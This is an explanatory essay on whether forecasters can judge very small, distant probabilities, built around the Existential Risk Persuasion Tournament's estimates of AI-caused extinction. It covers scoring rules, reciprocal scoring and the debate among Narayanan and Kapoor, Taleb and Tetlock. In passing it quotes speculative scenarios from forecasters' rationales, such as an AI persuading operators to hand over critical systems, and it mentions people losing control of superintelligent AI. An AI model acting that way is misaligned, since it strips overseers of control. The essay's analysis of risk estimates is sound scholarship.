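# Can forecasters distinguish very small probabilities and stay calibrated beyond a year?

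## What it means for a probability forecast to be good

A probability forecast expresses how likely an event is as a number, such as a 10% chance of rain tomorrow or a 70% chance that a ceasefire holds until June. Researchers have checked many forecasts of events that were a few months away and neither very likely nor very unlikely, and found that some people are good at making them. People who study catastrophic risks now ask for probability forecasts of events that may be decades away and have never happened before.

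Many of those numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. One question asked for the probability that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030. The median answer among the superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, was 0.0001%, or 1 in 1,000,000, as Rose Hadshar and the Institute reported in a joint post. Their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The medians among the tournament's AI experts were higher, at 0.02% for extinction and 0.35% for catastrophe.

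Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters' figure for extinction should have been 0.1% instead of 0.0001%, a thousand times as high. With 8 billion people alive, the higher figure means 8 million expected deaths and the lower one means 8,000. The outcome alone can't show that the lower figure was wrong. Both forecasters were almost certain that people would still be alive in 2031, so survival would barely distinguish their forecasts, and extinction would leave no one to score them.

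Even forecasting tomorrow's rain raises a mild version of this problem. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) describes a television forecaster who announces a chance of rain every night, while rivals announce different chances for the same day, and asks how to measure the quality of these numbers. One wet day does not refute a forecast of 30%, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. But the forecaster gives a new forecast every night, so after a few hundred nights we can compare the stated chances with how often it rained.

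### Calibration and discrimination

A good probability forecaster has both calibration and discrimination, and it is possible to have either without the other. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

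In an invented example, Ruth, Omar and Ken forecast the same 20 events, and 6 of them happen. Events of this kind have also happened 30% of the time in the past, so their base rate is 30%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Omar | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Omar | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Ken | 30% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
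| Ken | 90% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Ruth looked up the base rate and gave it as her forecast for every question. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts add nothing to the historical record. They can't help someone who can prepare for only ten of the twenty events choose which ten. Omar is calibrated too, but he also divided the questions into a safer group and a riskier group, and the events in the riskier group did happen more often.

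Ken made the same split as Omar, so his discrimination is just as good, but his numbers are far too high. This is a more forgivable fault than it looks. Anyone with a long enough list of Ken's old forecasts can learn to read his "90%" as 50% and his "30%" as 10%, and after that correction Ken is as useful as Omar. No such correction rescues Ruth. (It does need the long list, though, and for forecasts of human extinction there isn't one.)

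Ruth and Omar also gave different probabilities to every event, though both were perfectly calibrated, so calibration does not pick out one true probability for each event. Dawid argues more carefully for a similar conclusion, that the risk in an individual case is relative to a specified body of information. Omar had more information than Ruth, or used it better.

Real records are noisier than this table. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 10% on each of ten independent questions will see none of the events happen about 35% of the time, and two or more of them about 26% of the time. So even at ordinary probabilities, a mismatch between forecasts and frequencies is weak evidence of miscalibration unless there are many questions.

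### Two ways to keep score

Tournaments need a single number for each forecast, and most of them use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Some authors double all of these figures, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

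Averaged over the 20 questions, Ruth scores 0.21, Omar 0.17 and Ken 0.27. Ken comes last, behind the woman who only looked up the base rate, although he knew more than she did. The reason becomes visible when the average is split into parts, a standard technique that Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, trace to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1987:

mean Brier score = base-rate term + calibration error − discrimination

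The base-rate term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for all three forecasters, and Ruth's score is exactly 0.21. The discrimination term measures how far the observed frequency in each pile is from the overall 30%. The observed frequencies in Omar's piles were 10% and 50%, each 0.2 away, so the average squared distance is 0.04 and his score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. Ken's discrimination term is also 0.04, but his stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by 0.2 in one pile and 0.4 in the other. The average of those squared errors is 0.10, so his score is 0.21 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.27.

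The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 in both cases.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score is −0.61 for reporting 70%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%, so this rule penalizes the overconfident report more than the underconfident one.

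The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that then happens. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but can still recover with good forecasts afterwards. The logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended logarithmic scoring for tournaments about existential risk, partly for this reason and partly because they wanted a rule more sensitive to differences among low probabilities. Under either rule, though, different low forecasts score almost the same if the event doesn't happen.

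### How superforecasters earned the name

The label comes from four years of forecasting tournaments, from 2011 to 2015, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the winning team, their own Good Judgment Project, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers.

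At the end of each year, the project took its top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that a season generally lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, and that superforecasters were chosen only by their ranking at its end, so credentials and subject knowledge did not count.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's main paper on the subject, reports that the top forecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. Among thousands of volunteers, some will finish near the top by chance, but if luck were the main explanation, their accuracy should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. Some of their continued accuracy may have come from working with other top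 forecasters, since the project also found that forecasters do better in teams. Either way, the result is strong evidence of a lasting skill.

However, this evidence is about a particular kind of question. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. That is impressive for questions about wars and elections, but the measure doesn't distinguish a forecast of 0.0001% from one of 0.1%, since both are below 50%. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the XPT, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. He said of probabilities far below that range that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

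### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. (Hadshar's table of AI forecasts lists 88 superforecasters, so the groups behind particular medians do not match the headcount exactly.) The experts specialised in various fields relevant to existential risk, and only about 30 of them are listed as AI experts in Hadshar's table. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

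Neither group was a random sample. Readers who had gone through the full results pointed out two relevant figures in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians may therefore lean towards the views of people who were already worried, or at least of people willing to spend months debating extinction risk.

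The tournament had four stages, and discussion widened over the first three. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, describes how participants first forecast alone on a set of 59 questions. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let them debate again and asked everyone for new individual forecasts. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written rationales.

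Questions about catastrophe and extinction usually covered three dates, 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the median forecasts rise steeply with each date. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction, for example, rises from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100. According to Karger, the organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. That work at least ensured that participants who gave different numbers were disagreeing about the same event.

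Rewarding accuracy was harder because no organiser can hold back a prize until 2100. For every date after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came. This measures intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's forecasts, and it can be scored at once. Hadshar points to some evidence linking this skill to accuracy at short range, but nobody has yet been able to check whether the link holds at long range.

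### Late feedback and missing feedback

Forecasts like the XPT's are hard to test for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is how far ahead they look. For example, a question about whether solar power will supply half of the world's electricity in 2050 involves ordinary probabilities. If a few hundred people answer a few hundred questions like it, their calibration and discrimination will be as easy to measure as anyone's, but not until 2050. In its announcement, the Institute said it hopes to compare the same people's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which is a sensible but very slow plan.

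Rarity is a different problem, and waiting does much less to solve it. If a forecaster gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an enormous earthquake in a certain region next month, we will know within weeks whether it happened. It almost certainly won't, but that would also be true if the right probability were 1 in 1,000. Learning anything about the forecaster requires either the earthquake or a very large number of similar forecasts.

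So far the XPT has produced feedback only on questions where neither problem is severe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes at the time. (The total is higher than Clancy's 59, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question.) These 38 were short-term questions on matters such as renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

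Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 are hard to check for two reasons. Most of the people who made them will not live to see the outcome, and the absence of a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which estimates were better. The superforecasters' median was about 2% and the AI experts' was 12%, so reaching 2100 without a catastrophe is only about 1.1 times as probable under the first estimate as under the second.

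## The case that these probabilities are too unreliable to use

Perhaps governments should ignore an estimate of AI catastrophe if nobody can check it for decades. Such doubts are much older than AI. Mellers and colleagues count John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those sceptical of assigning probabilities to unique events.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) limit their objection to the use of extinction forecasts in public policy. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind if academics or companies forecast human extinction. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's number can't provide one unless the forecaster can explain how they reached it. The explanation matters more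 when the policy is drastic. Even a 1% risk could seem to justify halting AI development, because billions of lives are at stake.

Published estimates vary widely, which gives their complaint some force. They report that in the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Estimates are still far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, beside an expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death. These estimates don't all cover the same dates or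 define catastrophe the same way, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Past frequencies, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory, or a personal judgment backed by a good record.

Past frequencies work well for car insurance. An insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed, and although using a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so, it is still accurate enough to set a premium. Comparisons are looser for political events. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan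 and Kapoor argue that none of these help with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing precedents. No asteroid has wrecked civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large ones hit by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct estimate would leave open whether people could control such an AI.

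The only remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT forecasters' probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". The forecasters wrote long rationales, but Narayanan and Kapoor found in them mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade operators to hand over critical systems, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

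### Why a good record may not help

A forecaster's past successes may not be enough reason to trust a number the forecaster can't explain. If someone with a brilliant record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is about as different from the questions on which forecasters have earned their records as an alien landing is from an election.

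Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can make enormous errors about rare events without much effect on their overall score. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 as 1 in 100. G therefore greatly overestimates the very small probabilities that matter for extinction, but those questions are a small part of the total and barely affect the average score. They calculate that, to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better than G, each forecaster would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

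Those figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, which is an odd set-up because most of the difference between their scores then comes from who happened to get the easier questions. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either rule, and far fewer if every question were a long shot. The Good Judgment Project had only about 500 events in four years, so the practical worry remains, but "undetectable" is too strong a word for the difference.

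Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible for the experts but less convincing for the XPT's superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup.

Their other reason is that the logarithmic score penalizes false near-certainty so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of a range. They put this more carefully in a footnote, where they say that the rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks that 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure should therefore report about 0.5%, which looks inflated next to 0.01% but is the correct number for calculating expected deaths.

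Agreement in a later tournament might not be reassuring either, because reciprocal scoring would give participants a reason to start from the XPT's published medians.

### What they would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk were negligible. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), gives examples such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and research into how criminals actually use AI. The essay opposes limits on who may build or release powerful AI, on the grounds that such limits concentrate power and create single points of failure.

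Narayanan and Kapoor still give forecasting a smaller role. They favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these resolve often enough to build a meaningful track record. They also want policymakers to disregard surveys that combine researchers' guesses without explaining the reasoning behind them.

### Yes-or-no skill and the size of disasters

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, the former options trader Nassim Taleb (2019) raises a different objection, that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how large an event will be. For wars, pandemics and market crashes, a few extreme cases can account for most of the total harm, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

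His example is a bet on calm markets. Every day for a week, the bettor receives 1 − x², where x is the size of that day's price move. A day with no movement earns 1, and a big move costs a lot. The bettor forecasts that the average move will be below 1.

| Week | Daily moves | Average move | Forecast | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Correct | 2 |
| One shock | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | Correct | −18 |

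The forecast is right by the same margin both times, but the bettor is ruined in the second week. Something similar happened to the bank Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 prepared for a collapse in property prices. It was right about the collapse but lost $10 billion because its positions paid off only if the collapse was mild.

The same problem affects estimates of expected harm. Suppose there is a probability P that a disaster kills more than K people. Multiplying K by P treats every such disaster as if it killed exactly K. If the death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, a common model of fat tails, the true expected harm is larger by a factor of

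α / (α − 1)

where a lower α means a fatter tail. For the familiar pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, α is about 1.16 and the factor is more than 7. At 1 or below the formula breaks down, because the expected harm is infinite. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put pandemics in that range, and they dismissed the use of forecasting tournaments to judge extreme risks as a "masquerade".

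Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that superforecasting research had never tried to distinguish very small probabilities. The question writers had deliberately picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

They also argued that the two approaches fit together. Better forecasters can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share do so in 67%. How many false alarms to accept is a question of values, and Taleb's warnings do apply to that question. But anyone who wants precautions against serious threats and not silly ones has to judge how likely each threat is. Otherwise a sufficiently frightening story could stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron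 Collider.

Tetlock and colleagues, who ran the project that gave superforecasters their name, also made large concessions. They wrote that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that no one had ever tested whether superforecasters can cope with extreme risks. These concessions damage the case for the XPT's smallest numbers more than anything in Taleb's mathematics does.

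Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected Tetlock's view that his approach and theirs are complementary. They asked what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%, and said that skill at predicting whether a disaster passes a threshold "provides no information" about the expected harm beyond it. Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about a paper they wrote together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which distinguished yes-or-no bets from open-ended exposures. Tetlock now cites it as evidence that the approaches are complementary, while Taleb draws the opposite conclusion from it.

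The claim that P gives "no information" about expected harm is wrong as stated, because the expected harm from disasters above K is at least K × P, so a higher P raises the minimum. The objection is also weaker for the XPT's questions than for pandemics in general. The death toll from extinction doesn't vary in proportion to the population, at least if we count only people alive at the time. The XPT's catastrophes kill between 10% and 100% of humanity, so assuming that each kills only 10% understates the deaths by at most a factor of ten. Disagreement about the probability can be a bigger problem. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of 35.

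### What the numbers are for

*The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), is less about whether such estimates are accurate than about why people exchange them. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Harford says people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision.

Even an accurate forecast may not help much. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They might have got the total exactly right, but they hadn't considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. He asks whether exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about preventing disaster. He is more positive about forecasts of smaller losses from AI, since people can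 check those and may learn something about the larger risks.

In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argues that the error bars around official forecasts of economic growth depend on a chain of modelling choices that nobody can verify, and that most sources of uncertainty can't be turned into numbers. He would prefer forecasters to describe how their story might fail and what people could do then. Recht does not discuss AI risk, but if he is right about economic growth, which statisticians have measured for decades, the problem is surely worse for human extinction.

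### Unverified is not the same as uninformative

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that estimates of extinction risk from AI are unverified. But to support their policy conclusion, they would also have to show that the estimates are uninformative, so that a government would do just as well without them. An unverified estimate can still be informative, just as a good doctor's guess about a disease they have never treated is worth more than a passer-by's.

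Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI forecasters, unlike the doctor, have no special knowledge or evidence that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They may be right, but the wide disagreement doesn't prove it. When estimates differ by a factor of 100, most of them must be badly wrong. But the better-informed people could still be closer to the truth, and defenders of rough probabilities rely on that possibility.

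The objection also applies to confident reassurance that the risk is negligible. That is also a claim about a very small probability, and no past frequencies, theory or scored record support it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid making this claim, since a policy can work even if the risk is negligible without assuming that it is. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented under their essay that so much uncertainty should undermine this claim too.

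They also struggle to avoid using such probabilities themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times too high for that label. This implies a cut-off for optimism of roughly 0.015%, which is hard to make sense of if these probabilities are only feelings.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress, makes the same point in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent. Its first example is early March 2020, when some people thought a global Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. One case chosen with hindsight proves little, and the group also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came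 to nothing. Its comparison with nuclear war is stronger. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet few people would conclude that governments should stop worrying about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advocates of restrictions must defend their high estimates because they use them to justify limiting people's freedom. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo distrust single-number forecasts just as much, but they put the burden of proof on the other side, demanding "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes a risk that threatens survival and can spread and multiply. The unreliability of the numbers therefore doesn't favour either policy without a moral and political decision about who has to prove what.

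### The factual claims behind the case

Much of the case depends on testable claims. The most important is that the skill forecasters show on ordinary questions fades when the probabilities are very small or the dates very distant. Tetlock and colleagues expected skill to fade somewhat as events became rarer, but they said nobody knew where this would start.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that nothing observable today helps much in estimating the risk of extinction. If smaller accidents or the pace of AI progress turned out to be good guides to that risk, a forecaster's record on those subjects would be some evidence of how well they estimate it. Their claim that estimates are biased upwards has the least support so far, because it rests on guesses about motives and incentives rather than a measured error.

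Their advice to governments also depends on enough good policies being worth having whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Whistleblower protection is probably one such policy, and the AI Futures Project supports it too. But the decision whether to halt the training of more powerful AI depends on how large the risk is, so whoever makes it will be relying on some estimate, even if they never write it down.

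## The case that rough probabilities still carry information

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, reason roughly that if officials are going to rely on unwritten estimates anyway, they might as well write them down. They argue that rough numbers are better than none, and that organisers can reward careful forecasting even on questions whose answers will come too late to be useful. They don't insist that their forecasters' numbers are right, and Karger has said that the XPT's estimates may be too high or too low.

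### Choosing without a number

Governments can't prepare for every disaster that someone warns them about. Contingency planning "becomes very expensive very fast", as Tetlock and colleagues put it, so officials have to rank threats, based partly on how likely they think each one is.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.02%. A finance minister who refuses because nobody can know the probability is still acting as if it were below 0.02%.

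Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a scored record of past forecasts. Presumably he would have been, although the question assumes that such a record would cover events as rare as pandemics.

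The argument shows that officials need probabilities, but not that anyone can supply good ones. The minister only has to know whether the true figure is above or below 0.02%, but forecasters may be unable to tell even that. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, the median forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts are on opposite sides of that threshold, so the two groups would give the minister opposite advice.

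### What "possible" means

People who avoid numbers usually fall back on words, which readers interpret very differently. Mellers and colleagues describe studies in which psychologists asked people to translate such words into probabilities. For "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. If that middle half ran from 20% to 63%, a quarter of readers would take "possible" to mean less than 20% and another quarter more than 63%. People also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event, and most think "a good chance" of being assaulted is higher than "a good chance" of rain.

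In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put the chances of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds than that, and the invasion failed.

Since 2015, US intelligence analysts have had an official scale of seven phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. The scale is still coarse. Two analysts could both describe the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 as "Remote", the lowest phrase, even if one meant 1 in 5,000 and the other 1 in 1,000,000.

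Finer probabilities seem to carry information, at least on ordinary questions. When researchers rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, which erases the difference between 58% and 62%, the Brier scores got significantly worse. This is good evidence against using vague words instead of numbers, but it comes from geopolitical questions with short horizons.

Numerical forecasts also leave a record of what people believed. Karger compares forecasts of existential risk with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he would like a similar record of how beliefs about catastrophe change. Rosenberg similarly argues that if researchers document now what different groups expect AI's economic effects to be, governments can later see which group to trust. That should work for economic effects, but there is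 no equivalent of monthly inflation figures for extinction, so forecasters of extinction need some other kind of feedback.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the substitute for a missing outcome that the XPT later adapted for its distant dates. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
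2. Each forecaster researches the question and submits a number.
3. The organisers find the median of each team.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close their number came to the *other* team's median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

If the other team's median is 3%, a forecast of 4% has a squared error of 1 and a forecast of 8% has a squared error of 25.

This could produce accurate forecasts because the teams can't talk to each other and need an answer to converge on. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes that answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. The truth is the obvious choice if each team expects the others to aim for it.

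Unfortunately it isn't the only one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three settle on it, because whoever deviates loses the prize.

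The paper rules out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that the others know somebody does. It also assumes everyone believes that anyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only answer that can win.

For AI risk, the weakest of these assumptions is that hard work leads to a single answer. Participants in the XPT studied the question for months and still disagreed widely. If Anna's research might lead her to either 0.1% or 10%, Bob may learn more about her forecast by finding out who her friends are than by doing the research himself.

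### How the prize can reward conformity

The paper also gives a mathematical model in which each forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. The forecaster's best report is a weighted average:

report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is independent and unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others is their own estimate. Both parts of the formula are then the same number, and forecasters do best by reporting it honestly. A bigger prize also makes people work harder, which matters because organisers otherwise have no way to pay for effort on a question whose answer nobody can check.

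The prize distorts a forecaster's report when she thinks the others are wrong. Suppose she believes that a risk is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is (2 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 8%. That forecast includes most of the others' mistake, and she appears to the organisers to agree with them.

Karger and colleagues reply that if the other forecasters have excellent records, betting that they are biased is a losing strategy. This is reasonable for elections, but critics dispute whether a good record on other questions protects forecasters from bias about extinction.

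Private knowledge raises a similar problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. The paper's remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

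Forecasters could also be lazy, or cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, using more than two of them, and having outside judges reward good written explanations.

### Two trials of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one random group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to a superforecaster panel's. They told a control group that a lottery would decide the winners.

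| Group | Median error | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The last column includes each person's guesses at the low and high ends of the possible range.)

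Predicting the panel's estimate worked almost as well as predicting the actual outcome, though it was slightly worse on the fuller measure. The experiment is well designed, but it tests the method where it was most likely to succeed. Anyone can look up today's oil price, and in three weeks both the panel's estimate and the actual price will probably be close to it. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

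The second trial offers tentative evidence that rough forecasts carry information. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict US deaths from Covid under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research agreed with some of the ranking, such as placing bans on large gatherings low, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

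Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had known the true figures would probably have earned less than one who correctly guessed the other team's forecasts.

Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average they put the difference at 15%. That is small, but those forecasters had less reason to expect deep disagreement than people forecasting AI catastrophe do.

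### What predictions about other people revealed in the XPT

The XPT avoided part of this problem by collecting predictions of other people's forecasts separately, so nobody had to distort their own forecast to win the prize. But participants could predict those forecasts well without holding accurate beliefs about 2100.

The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the tournament's journal article, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

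Karger and colleagues think accountability explains the pattern. When forecasters will soon find out whether they were right, fear of embarrassment keeps them careful. When possible embarrassment is further away, they look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. This would also explain why four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading people, left both sides about where they started. Earlier research by Tetlock supports the idea, finding that forecasters rely more on their theories when feedback is a long way off, especially the "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

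But the same pattern could appear without motivated reasoning. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s *should* give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. A comment under the announcement quotes the full results as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least worried participants on 45 shorter-range questions, which both explanations predict.

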